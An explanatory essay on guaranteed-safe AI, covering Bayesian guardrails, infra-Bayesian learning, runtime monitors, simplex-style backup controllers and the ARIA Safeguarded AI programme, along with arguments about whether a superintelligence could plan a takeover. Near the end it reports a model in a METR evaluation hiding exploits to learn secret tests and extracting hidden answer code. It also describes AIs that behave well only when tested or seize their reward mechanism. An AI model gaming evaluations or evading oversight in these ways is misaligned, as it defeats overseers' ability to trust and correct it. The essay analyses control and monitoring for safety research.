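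The theorem also doesn't help against a flood that the agent doesn't cause. If the builder's pipe fills the tank whatever anyone does, every action leads to zero reward and the agent hands over to the mentor. Nobody can run the agent except with very simple lists of models, because calculating the weights takes too much computation.

### A guardrail made of cautious theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2024) uses similar mathematics for a guardrail, a separate component that rejects an agent's action if the risk of harm is too high. The guardrail has a list of weighted theories about the world, each of which gives a probability of harm for the proposed action. The aim is to find an upper bound on the true probability of harm without knowing which theory is true.

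The first result is for observations drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by the harm it predicts and picks the theory with the largest product. After enough observations, this theory never understates the true risk. But the theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, and an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns doesn't produce independent observations from a fixed distribution.

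The second result drops that assumption. Let δ be the chance of failure that people are willing to accept.

1. By the argument about 1/w, the weight of the true theory stays at or above δ times its starting weight for ever, with a probability of at least 1 − δ.
2. Choose a number α smaller than δ times that starting weight.
3. Keep every theory whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the heavier theories. The combined weight is never more than 1, so the true theory is among those kept.
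4. Report the highest risk that any of the kept theories gives. The true risk cannot be higher.

Suppose the agent wants to leave the tank's valve shut for ten hours, and the guardrail considers three theories:

| Theory | Current weight | Chance of an overflow |
|---|---|---|
| The inflow never exceeds 4 | 70% | 0% |
| A leaking main sometimes adds water | 25% | 2% |
| Storms are common and severe | 5% | 60% |

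With α = 0.1, the guardrail drops the third theory and reports a risk of 2%, below the weighted average of 3.5%. With α = 0.01, it keeps all three and reports 60%. If the theories started with equal weights and δ is 5%, the theorem requires α to be below 0.017, so the guarantee holds only for α = 0.01. With a thousand equally weighted theories, α would have to be below 0.00005. Adding theories makes it more likely that the true one is on the list, but it makes the guardrail more conservative.

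Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails in a game with ten possible actions, in which a bomb ended the round if a reward exceeded a threshold. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little reward. With α close to 1, it usually underestimated the risk of dangerous actions, and the agent died often. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories. The list of at most 1,024 candidate theories always included the true one, so the experiment could not show what happens when the true theory is missing.

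They also discuss a difficulty that more data can't remove. A theory about when the floor gets wet and a theory about when the sensor *reports* a wet floor make identical predictions until the sensor fails or somebody tampers with it. With a small enough α, the guardrail probably keeps both theories, and it can then block the first act of tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm. In practice, a neural network would have to estimate the weights and risks. They list as an open problem how to stop the agent from finding loopholes in those estimates, similar to the warehouse shortcut.

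### When the truth is not on the list

Both theorems assume realizability, which means the true description of the world is among the hypotheses considered. The argument about 1/w depends on this assumption, because the cancellation in step 3 works only if one of the models assigns the observations their actual probabilities.

Cohen and Hutter's safety proof holds under a slightly weaker assumption than the one they make. It requires only that the twin be on the list, and the twin leaves out everything the real world does after E. The list can therefore omit a cause, like the float switch, that has no effect until E happens. But the twin must still give the right probabilities for everything the agent observes before E.

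A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose storms hit the tank at random in 30% of hours, and a storm floods the room if the valve is shut. The guardrail starts with equal weights on two theories, one in which storms come in 10% of hours and one in which they come in 60%.

1. After 1,000 hours there have been about 300 storms.
2. Each storm favours the 60% theory by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6, and each dry hour favours the 10% theory by a factor of 0.9/0.4 = 2.25.
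3. In total, the evidence favours the 10% theory by 2.25⁷⁰⁰/6³⁰⁰, or about 12 trillion to one.

After 100 hours the odds were only about 20 to 1, so a guardrail with a small α would still have kept the 60% theory and overstated the risk, which is the safer error. After 1,000 hours, unless α is extremely small, the guardrail has dropped that theory and reports a risk of 10% for an action whose real risk is 30%, so the extra data has made it less safe.

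According to Bengio and colleagues, if observations are independent and the true theory is missing, the weight moves to the theories with the smallest relative entropy to the truth, which are those that predict the data best on average. These theories may not be the best at predicting harm.

In this example, an engineer could notice that 30% matches neither theory, but an omitted cause doesn't always leave such a trace. If every theory on the list assumes that the inflow doesn't depend on the water level, and the level has never dropped to 45, the theories can fit all the data and still be wrong about the float switch. Cohen and Hutter's agent might avoid opening the valve out of pessimism, but the guardrail would have no theory under which opening it causes harm.

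An enormous list of models is one way to satisfy realizability. Cohen and Hutter mention the set of all world models that a computer could in principle approximate, which they consider large enough to make the assumption harmless. But nobody can compute with this set. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that any family of models containing an exact description of the physical world would be intractably large, because the world is far more complex than the agent inside it.

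Other agents make this problem worse. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the example of two players, Alice and Bob, who each try to learn which strategy from a shared list the other is using. A strategy that does well against everything on the list may not be on the list. If Alice uses a strategy on the list, Bob may have to use one that isn't, in which case Alice faces a strategy she has not considered. Finding a natural list without this defect is still an open problem.

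So these theorems don't supply the missing ε for an AI in an open world. Any bound they give depends on how much weight the designers gave the truth at the start, and that weight may be zero if the truth includes a cause nobody has thought of.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism, developed mainly by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, is an attempt to do without an exact true model. For each action, a hypothesis in this theory gives a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next, so it doesn't have to give a probability for everything. The distribution that applies can be a different member of the set each time, for any reason, even in response to what the agent did before.

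In the storm example, the hypothesis "storms come in between 20% and 40% of hours" is true if the chance is 30%, and it stays true if the chance drifts from 25% to 35% over the year. The agent can learn such a hypothesis without knowing what makes the chance drift. Like the cautious verifier, the agent judges each action by the worst-case expectation over the set, but it has to learn from experience which set to use.

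Updating also works differently from Bayes' rule. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent carries forward the value they would have had rather than simply discarding them. This keeps its later choices consistent with the plan it made at the start (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*). If every set contains just one distribution, the procedure reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

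The main results are about regret. Let V be the highest average reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis but not what the world would pick from the sets. The regret after T rounds is T × V minus the learner's expected total reward. Kosoy introduced the setting in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) and proved that for a large class of problems the regret grows only in proportion to √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks like 1/√T.

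Appel and Kosoy improved this bound and extended the theory to tasks that consist of many steps, such as a robot working among people whose behaviour nobody can describe with fixed probabilities. Their learner makes its predictions by running an imaginary betting market:

- Each hypothesis has a bettor, who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions keep falling outside its sets.
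- A further bettor makes money if the market keeps expecting more reward than actually arrives.
- The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can then go on winning for ever, so the predictions can't stay wrong in either of these ways for long.

The proof holds even if nobody knows how selections are made within the sets. But Appel and Kosoy say their method is not computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient learner for a special case, in which linear equations relate each action to the average outcome. Several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so an efficient method for any of them would also efficiently solve a huge range of problems for which no efficient method is known.

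Working programs are only beginning to appear. Aryal and colleagues present what they call the first proof of concept of an infra-Bayesian learning agent. The agent had lower worst-case regret than standard learning agents in an environment where no single probability was justified. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, so it can't yet track the water in a tank.

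### What infra-Bayesianism still assumes

The list still has to contain a true hypothesis, although that hypothesis can now be vague. If storms come in half of all hours and the only set of probabilities on the list stops at 40%, the guarantee fails just as it does for a single wrong probability. Designers can always add the hypothesis that anything might happen, but the resulting guarantee is vacuous, so the true hypothesis also has to be narrow enough to give a meaningful guarantee. Unlike the designers of a single cautious model, they can list several limits on the inflow and let the learner compete with the tightest one that is true. This is real progress, but it doesn't help with the sewage in the tank if no hypothesis covers water quality.

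An agent can have low regret and still be unsafe. Suppose it earns 1 for each dry day and 0 for each flood. Over T = 10,000 days, a regret of √T allows 100 more floods than an agent that knew the true hypothesis would have had. That may be acceptable if each flood only wets the basement, but not if the first one destroys the building. The theorems about repeated rounds don't cover that case, because they assume there is always another round.

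Cohen and Hutter point out that no regret bound is possible in environments that may contain such traps, because an agent that learns by trial and error may fall into one. Their agent therefore has a mentor. They report that Kosoy also used a mentor for this purpose in 2019 and obtained a regret bound for environments with traps, but that the proof assumed a finite set of models that included the true one.

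## Can monitoring, short horizons and narrow tasks make up for an imperfect model?

Even if nobody can bound the chance that a model is wrong, an operator may find out that it is wrong before any harm occurs. A runtime monitor is a component that compares observations with the model's predictions during operation and triggers a fallback when they disagree. It repeats four steps:

1. Use the world model to work out which sensor readings are possible at the end of the next period.
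2. Take the readings, allowing for the known error of the sensors.
3. If the model allows these readings, let the AI continue.
4. If it does not, the model is wrong somewhere, and the proofs that rely on it no longer apply. Hand control to a simpler, more cautious backup.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* treats monitoring as an extra layer of defence for cases where the model and the world differ. She suggests it for the table-tennis robot, whose simulated rubber nobody has certified. A monitor could detect when real balls bounce differently from the simulated ones.

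### A gauge on the tank

In the original model of the tank, at most 4 units an hour flow in and the open valve drains 5, so the level should fall from 50 to between 45 and 49 in an hour. If the builder's second pipe raises the inflow to 7, the gauge shows 52 instead. The operator learns within an hour that the model is wrong, even if she has no idea why, and the tank will not overflow for another 24 hours.

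An inaccurate gauge delays the alarm. If each reading can be off by 5 units, a comparison of two readings can be off by 10. The gap between the real level and the highest level the model allows grows by 3 units an hour, so it first exceeds 10 units at the fourth hourly reading, and the alarm comes then, with 21 hours left.

Other surprises are harder to catch. The table assumes hourly readings from an exact gauge, an open valve and a starting level of 50.

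| Event | First reading that contradicts the model | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| A second pipe adds 3 units an hour | After 1 hour | 24 h |
| A float switch opens that pipe once the level falls to 45 | After 6 hours | 26 h 30 min |
| A surge brings 60 units in one hour | After the tank has overflowed | None |
| Sewage enters, but the total inflow stays below 4 | Never | None, as the water is already foul |

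The surge fills the tank in about 55 minutes, because there are only 50 units of free space and the valve removes 5 units an hour. A continuous gauge would raise the alarm within minutes, but the backup could do nothing more because the valve is already open.

The second pipe causes the same problem more slowly, because the open valve can't keep up with it. The 24 hours help only if the operator can do something else, such as shut off the supply or bring in a pump.

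### When a monitor can help

A monitor prevents harm only if the time needed to detect the error, plus the time needed to respond, is shorter than the time until the harm. This leads to four conditions:

- The error must affect something that the sensors measure. The level gauge can't detect sewage. A planner that searches through many plans may also find one whose side effects no sensor registers.
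- The harm must develop slowly compared with the readings and the response.
- Someone must still be able to stop or undo the damage. An operator can drain a tank that is filling up, but nobody can recall a virus that has spread from a laboratory. Ammann's own list of dangers includes an AI that copies itself to other computers, and shutting down the original would not remove the copies.
- The backup must not depend on the assumption that failed.

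When all four conditions hold, a monitor can replace a demanding assumption with a weaker one. Suppose the tank also has an emergency hatch that drains 20 units an hour. It opens within an hour of the first reading that contradicts the original model, then stays open. Assume only that the inflow never exceeds 20 units an hour.

1. As long as the readings agree with the model, the level never rises from one reading to the next. It is therefore at most 50 at the last normal reading.
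2. In the hour before the alarm the level rises by at most 20 − 5 = 15, to 65. In the hour before the hatch opens it rises by at most another 15, to 80.
3. The valve and the hatch then drain 25 units an hour between them, so the level falls.

The level never exceeds 80, however long the tank operates. Without the hatch, an assumed limit of 20 guaranteed only 3 hours and 20 minutes without overflow. A permanently open hatch would also prevent overflow, but it would empty the tank within hours. The monitor lets the operator keep the hatch shut until she needs it.

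The operator should compare the readings with the original limit of 4, even though the proof uses 20. A monitor based on the more cautious model would accept a rise of 15 units an hour as normal and miss the second pipe. But a stricter monitor raises more false alarms. If one reading in a thousand is faulty, hourly readings produce about nine false alarms a year, and each one opens the hatch.

### Checking only for a way back

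The simplex architecture is an established way to use a controller that nobody can fully verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its main parts as a high-performance primary controller, a simpler backup controller, and a monitor that checks for imminent violations of safety limits. In Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup controller performs a fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling up.

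This monitor uses the model to check whether the system is getting too close to a limit. Unlike the monitor on the tank, it does not test whether the model is right.

In the original design, engineers have to prove in advance that the backup is safe, which is difficult for complicated systems. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed this requirement. Their version works like this:

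1. The advanced controller, which could be an AI, proposes one command.
2. A second controller proposes a sequence that starts with this command and ends somewhere the system can safely remain. For a car, the sequence might end with parking at the side of the road.
3. A decision module uses a model of the system to check the whole sequence, assuming that the system repeats the last command for ever.
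4. If the sequence is safe, the module carries out the first command and stores the rest as a backup plan.
5. If the sequence is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

Neither controller has to be reliable, because the system starts with a safe plan and the module only replaces it with another safe plan. "The stored plan is safe from here on" is therefore an inductive invariant. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the module never overrides the advanced controller if each of that controller's commands leaves a way back to safety, the second controller always finds that way, and the module recognises it.

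For the tank, the backup plan is to leave the valve open. Suppose the level is 80 and the AI requests to shut the valve for an hour. The level can reach 84 at most, and opening the valve then brings it down, so the module allows the request. At 97 the module blocks it, because the level could reach 101 before the valve opened again. Neither decision requires predicting what the AI will request in the second hour.

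Ammann uses this to answer the objection that guarantees will cover only short periods. The verifier only needs to check the AI's next step or two, because it tests whether the backup could still recover, not whether the AI's whole strategy is safe.

However, the design shortens only the period over which people have to predict the AI. The backup plan has to stay safe indefinitely, so people still have to model the world for that long. For example, leaving the valve open is safe only if the inflow never stays above 5 for long. The advantage is that people can choose a backup simple enough to reason about, which they cannot do with the AI's own plans.

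### Fifteen aircraft and half a foot

Mehmood and colleagues tested their design on simulated F-16 aircraft. The second controller used neural networks based on ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system in which Bak and Tran found collisions. In the largest test, 15 aircraft started around a circle 90,000 feet across and flew towards its centre. They had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. The model had 240 variables.

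Two aircraft collided when the networks flew them alone, but with the decision module, no two came closer than 1,500.5 feet. They flew in a pattern something like a roundabout, although nobody had programmed one. This is good evidence that unreliable components can form a safe system, at least when the model is right.

The module left only half a foot to spare because it is designed to interfere as little as possible. In a test with four aircraft, the networks alone kept them 5,342 feet apart, but with the module they passed 1,600 feet apart. An error in the model could easily use up such a small margin. The specification included some caution, since 1,500 feet is three times the distance that counts as a near collision, but a designer has to add that caution deliberately.

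Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that the checks assume an accurate model, but they don't consider this too demanding, because ordinary control theory assumes it too. That is a fair reply for aircraft, because engineers understand their motion well, but it doesn't help with an economy.

The module can also use a cautious model. In another simulation, seven robots crossed a circle while small disturbances changed their positions and speeds at every step. Computing every position they might reach took about two milliseconds. As in robust control, someone still has to justify the assumed size of the disturbances.

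### Guarantees that expire

The position paper also suggests approving an AI for a limited time. When the time runs out, operations shut down or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier has approved another period.

Regular monitoring helps a cautious model because each new reading replaces the worst-case prediction with the actual level. With an assumed inflow limit of 8 and the valve open, the level can rise by up to 3 units an hour, so the model can't guarantee the tank's safety indefinitely. But whenever the level is below 70, the verifier can approve the next ten hours, because the level can rise by at most 30 in that time. If the real inflow is usually below 4, the level keeps falling and the approvals can continue for years.

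Dividing a long run into short ones helps if the operator learns something between runs and is willing to stop. The division alone does not reduce the risk, because a hundred runs of ten hours contain as many steps as one run of a thousand hours, so the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ is the same. Shorter runs are easier to verify, but they leave less time to verify the next run.

Stopping must also be safe. A drone can land, but a power grid that shuts down causes a blackout. For fast aircraft that cannot stop in the air, Mehmood and colleagues suggest flying in non-crossing circles until people can intervene. This is a temporary solution, since the aircraft will run out of fuel.

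### The domains Ammann accepts

Ammann considers GS AI best for domains that scientists understand well and where chaotic dynamics don't dominate. She excludes chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. She also excludes problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their actions average out.

Her examples of suitable tasks are managing electrical grids, supply chains and research processes. The reasoning about averages works well for an ordinary day on a grid. If the demand of 10,000 households varies independently, their total demand varies about a hundredth as much, in percentage terms, as a single household's. But the reasoning fails when people react to the same event. An AI that balances the grid by changing prices could cause thousands of people to switch on their heaters at once, so the model would have to include how people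 respond to prices.

Ammann also limits how capable the AI may be. GS AI is meant for systems that could greatly help someone cause large-scale harm, but that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. This restriction is sensible because an AI beyond that limit might use causes that no physicist could have put into the model.

She expects wide coverage to come from many narrow applications. The same methods and tools could produce one verified system for a water supply and another for a railway, without anyone modelling the whole world. This avoids the hardest modelling problem, but the separate guarantees would not cover harm caused by interactions between the systems.

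### Two objections from Hatfield-Dodds

In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that GS AI is feasible, but about the need for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when they argue that it is important. He admitted that different people often make the two arguments.

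The best answer is that narrow systems can reduce the danger from general ones. Verified software and well-protected power and water supplies would make it harder for any attacker, human or AI, to cause a disaster. Defenders would have to model the system under attack and the ways to reach it, but not the attacker's mind. One participant replied that better software security would be welcome but was not really an AI safety agenda. Another thought security and AI safety were inseparable, because a hostile state could steal a powerful model from a poorly protected laboratory.

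This answer justifies work on narrow systems, but it doesn't make general AI safe. Hatfield-Dodds is largely right on this point. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme originally hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifying gatekeeper. In the thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely, and that the programme now aims to make society more resilient. A gatekeeper for one company's grid controller doesn't restrain a general-purpose AI that somebody else runs without one.

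His other objection is that anyone who really trusted the guarantee would see no use for monitoring, though he welcomes it. That would be true if the guarantee were unconditional, but the tank's guarantee depends on the inflow staying within its limit, and the monitor checks whether it does.

The proof also makes the monitor more useful by identifying which assumptions to watch and how much time remains once one of them fails. In the hatch example, the monitor is itself part of a proof, which holds for an inflow five times as large as the original model allowed. Still, the objection is a fair warning about the word "guaranteed", because an operator who needs a monitor doesn't fully trust the model and should say so when she quotes the guarantee.

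### Safety as continual control

Dietterich argued in the dispute over self-driving cars that nobody can prove safety in an open world. He has since set out an alternative in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems* (2025), which adopts Nancy Leveson's view that safety is a control problem. On this view, people have to keep a system safe despite constant disturbances, as a thermostat keeps a room warm despite open windows.

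The controller here is mostly human and includes the organisations that build, operate and maintain the system, along with regulators and elected officials. The disturbances include unknown unknowns, changes in the environment, budget cuts and staff reductions. Systems also tend to drift towards the limits of safe operation. For the tank, a disturbance might be a manager cancelling pipe inspections to save money, which equations for the water would not include.

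Dietterich therefore regards design as never finished. He borrows the phrase "poised to adapt" from the safety researcher David Woods, and wants engineers to keep their design tools and records ready so they can resume work whenever the system encounters something new. Some repairs are small, such as adding a newly discovered hazard to a vehicle's path planner, but others require redesigning the whole system.

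Organisations need warning before harm occurs, so Dietterich recommends counting anomalies and near misses. Some near misses are easy to record, such as a tank level that rises to 93 before the override brings it down. Others do not show up in the usual data. In one of his examples, a pedestrian jumps out of the way of a car. The car records that it kept the required two metres from her and reports no problem, although it would have come too close if she had stood still. Detecting such a near miss requires a causal model of what would have happened otherwise, and he says that researchers have not yet studied these cases.

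Anomaly detection has limits too. Dietterich and a colleague trained an image-recognition network on six kinds of object and then showed it four new kinds. The network represented many of the new images much like the familiar ones, so a detector that looks for unusual representations would miss them. Larger models trained on more varied data do much better, but detection still isn't guaranteed.

Continual control is more realistic than a single proof for a system that operates for decades in a changing environment. It is compatible with guaranteed-safe AI, since an approval that expires forces people to re-examine the system. But it works only if warnings come early enough for people to respond.

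### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was supposed to test such ideas on physical systems. Nine British research teams joined its applications area to develop quantitative safety guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). *March-April 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) lists the drug company AstraZeneca, the technology company Mind Foundry and several universities among the participants.

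When ARIA turned the programme towards cybersecurity, it also cancelled a separate machine-learning project and moved its £18m budget into tools for modelling and proof. According to Ammann's programme page, the first round of physical applications will still run to its scheduled end. The page also states that ARIA made the change because the original plan depended on the possibility that high-risk AI would not become openly available, which rapid progress has ruled out. This reason bears on Hatfield-Dodds's first objection.

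In one of the applications, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The team is now working with industrial partners on AI tools to cut costs and deliver more drugs on time. The programme page reports no proved safety property for any of these models, so the project is evidence that people can model parts of a supply chain, but not yet that they can guarantee any of its properties.

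The thesis still includes the designs described above. Ammann wants monitors to check whether observations fit the model, and describes future systems in which engineers certify a main controller, a monitor and a backup as a single unit. These remain plans, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

The cybersecurity work resembles the kind of demonstration Hatfield-Dodds asked for. Ammann's funding page invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs under clearly stated assumptions. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group then attacks each verified system. HACMS, an American military research programme, is a good precedent. Its verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a manned helicopter. The proofs covered the software's security and did not show that the helicopter would fly safely.

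In an interview published by ARIA in November 2025, Dalrymple named a formally verified firewall as his leading candidate for a first convincing result. Power grids and water systems used to send commands over dedicated wires, but many now use the internet, where attackers can reach them. A firewall is promising because it handles digital messages in formats that people have defined, which are much easier to model than a river or a market. It could stop an intruder from shutting the tank's valve remotely, but it would have no effect on the builder's second pipe.

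## Would an unpredictable world also stop dangerous AI and defeat other safety methods?

An AI that set out to cause a catastrophe would have to plan in the same unpredictable world as the people trying to stop it. Dalrymple and colleagues use this to answer the objection that the world may be too complex to model even in principle. They point out that many of the most worrying scenarios assume an AI that can make complicated plans and carry them out very reliably. They argue that if AI can become that dangerous, it must be possible to create sufficiently accurate world models.

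They give only the starting point and the conclusion. With the missing steps filled in, the argument is roughly this:

1. A dangerous AI makes complicated plans and carries them out reliably.
2. It can do so only if it can predict what its actions will lead to.
3. Reliable prediction requires an accurate model of the relevant part of the world.
4. So if AI can be dangerous, such a model is possible.
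5. People can obtain a model of this kind, check it, and use it to prove that an AI's actions are safe.

The argument is a problem for anyone who claims both that nobody can predict society and that a superintelligent AI will take it over by predicting everybody's moves. But GS AI depends on step 5, which does not follow from the other steps, and the first two steps are weaker than they look.

### How reliable are AI plans?

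The best-known measurements of how well AI systems carry out long tasks come from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI. METR gives AI agents software tasks and estimates how long human experts need for the same tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which a fitted curve puts the model's chance of success at 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%.

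Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives its 50% horizon as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The 80% horizons are much shorter. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's at 4 hours.

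In November, METR published an update that used longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

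These results are impressive but fall short of step 1. A plan made of five tasks, each with an independent 80% chance of success, succeeds only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would require many more very short tasks.

The tasks are also set in unusually predictable environments. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences from real work that METR acknowledged in its original study: a computer can score every task automatically, no other agents interfere, and very few tasks punish mistakes. Success at these tasks shows that an AI can plan in a self-contained computer environment, which people can already model fairly well, but it is little evidence that anyone can predict an economy.

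AI systems do worse in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal tasks and 9 minutes for Google's. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for unclear or unsolvable tasks, and the tasks differ from METR's, so the comparison is crude. But models also fell short in other tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows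 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

None of this is very reassuring. OpenAI's estimate for the two-to-four-hour tasks was only 23% in March. An AI also doesn't have to be a reliable planner to do things its designers meant to rule out. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model hid exploits in its submissions to learn about a secret set of tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

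### Steering without a forecast

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) question the assumption that a superintelligence would have practically unlimited power. Their main reason is chaos, which is a different obstacle from computational irreducibility. Chaos makes small errors grow exponentially, so detailed weather simulations become useless after about ten days. Heninger and Johnson argue that unlimited computing power would not remove this kind of limit, because some uncertainty at the scale of atoms is unavoidable and chaos can amplify it.

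Unpredictability makes some stories about superintelligence less plausible. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes one in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes its keeper's tone of voice in his next conversation, which starts a chain of events too intricate for any human to understand. To plan this, the AI would need an extraordinarily long and exact forecast.

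An agent that can keep correcting its course needs much less. Suppose a quantity's distance from a target doubles every minute, and an AI can measure this distance to within 0.001.

1. If the AI measures once and then only predicts, its error also doubles every minute. After ten minutes the error may exceed 1, since 0.001 × 2¹⁰ = 1.024.
2. If instead the AI measures every minute and pushes the quantity back by the measured distance, each push leaves the quantity within 0.001 of the target.
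3. The distance then grows to at most 0.002 before the next push, so the quantity stays within 0.002 of the target for as long as the AI continues.

The AI would need a measurement about a thousand times as accurate to forecast ten minutes further ahead, but only ten more pushes to control the quantity for another ten minutes. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay gave the example of pinball, where an expert keeps the ball where she can control it and away from the more chaotic regions.

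Step 2 is therefore too strong, because an AI can often succeed with a model that looks only a short way ahead. But it must stay in contact with whatever it is steering. This gives defenders some hope, since an AI that has to keep watching and intervening is easier to catch than one that acts once and waits. Another commenter said that other agents with faster feedback could undo the AI's work.

Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos in the brain may make people harder to manipulate with precision. One reply was that human manipulators often succeed without being superintelligent. For example, a fraudster who sends a million emails doesn't need to know which recipients will answer.

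### Would a superintelligence need trial and error?

Participants in a related online debate disagreed about whether a superintelligent AI could work everything out by simulation, without experiments. One thought it couldn't, because many practical problems take an impossible amount of computation to solve exactly, and fast approximations are sometimes badly wrong. For example, AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, occasionally makes large errors. Another participant replied that an AI trying to take over the world doesn't have to solve every problem. It could avoid relying on the hard ones and prepare several alternatives, so a 94% success rate on individual problems might produce a higher success rate overall.

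Those alternatives can greatly raise a plan's chance of success. If a plan has 20 steps and each works 94% of the time, the whole plan works 29% of the time. With one independent backup for every step, it works 93% of the time.

But a backup helps only if the AI notices the first failure, has time to try again, and does not fail again for the same reason. METR's data cast doubt on the last condition, because on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Failed attempts also give people a chance to notice what the AI is doing, so the need for trial and error makes monitoring more useful, provided the early failures are small and visible.

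### One working route is enough

Someone who wants to flood the room with the water tank can wedge the valve shut and wait, knowing only that water will keep coming. The engineer who guarantees that the room will stay dry needs an upper limit on the water from every source.

A world can be predictable enough for an attack but not for a guarantee. Suppose there are 20 possible routes to a flood, and the engineer's model of each has an independent 90% chance of being right. The chance that all 20 models are right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An attacker with the same models almost certainly has at least one that is right. Even if each model had only a 10% chance of being right, there would be an 88% chance that at least one was, though the attacker wouldn't know which and someone might catch him while he tried them.

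The engineer has advantages too. Her models can be conservative instead of exact, and the verifier only has to check the routes open to the plans it approves. She can also change the world to make it easier to model. An overflow pipe wide enough for any possible inflow closes every route that involves overfilling the tank, including ones she never thought of.

### Accidents and unreadable models

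Step 1 leaves out harm that an AI causes by predicting badly. Castle Bravo irradiated people although its designers did not plan to, and a factory AI whose world model omits a nearby river can poison the river unintentionally. An unpredictable world makes such accidents more likely, and they are not evidence that anyone, including the AI, has an accurate model.

Even an AI that plans well may hold its model in a form that nobody can check. A good table-tennis player can predict where the ball will land without being able to write down an equation, and a neural network's predictions may depend on billions of parameters that an auditor can't interpret. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and easy to understand, and the same doubt applies here. They propose, among other things, having language models write world models as probabilistic programs,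 which people can read, but they expect accuracy to be a main difficulty. If the AI writing the program is itself under suspicion, somebody also has to make sure that it has left nothing out.

Critics still can't claim that a part of the world is too chaotic for any useful model if an AI can reliably bring about an outcome there, because that reliability requires some regularity. For example, if an AI could reliably cause blackouts by switching off three particular substations, engineers could study the same weakness and perhaps prove that no outside command reaches those substations. That would rule out one way of causing a blackout, but the engineers wouldn't know how many others there are.

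### What each method assumes

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that the objection is "fully general", because every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. A world model makes these beliefs explicit. They argue that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means.

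Testing is reliable only if the conditions of use resemble those of the test. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that completes a million miles without intervention. They infer that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, although the usual 95% upper bound would be three in a million. The inference fails if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. It may also fail for an AI that can recognise a test and behaves well only during tests.

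Alignment training tries to give an AI goals that people approve of. It assumes that the trainers can express what they want, and that the AI adopts that goal rather than another that earns the same reward in training. For example, an AI rewarded for pleasing people might learn to take control of the reward mechanism instead. Alignment training also assumes that a goal which produces good behaviour in training will do so in new situations.

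A proof about an AI's outputs needs no assumption about its goals, because the verifier checks each output wherever it came from. In exchange, it needs a world model that allows for every relevant effect. The tank shows how differently the three methods can fail:

| Problem | A month of real testing | Training the AI to prevent overflows | A proof from the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second pipe is already connected | Reveals it | May teach the AI to cope | Fails if the assumed limit is too low |
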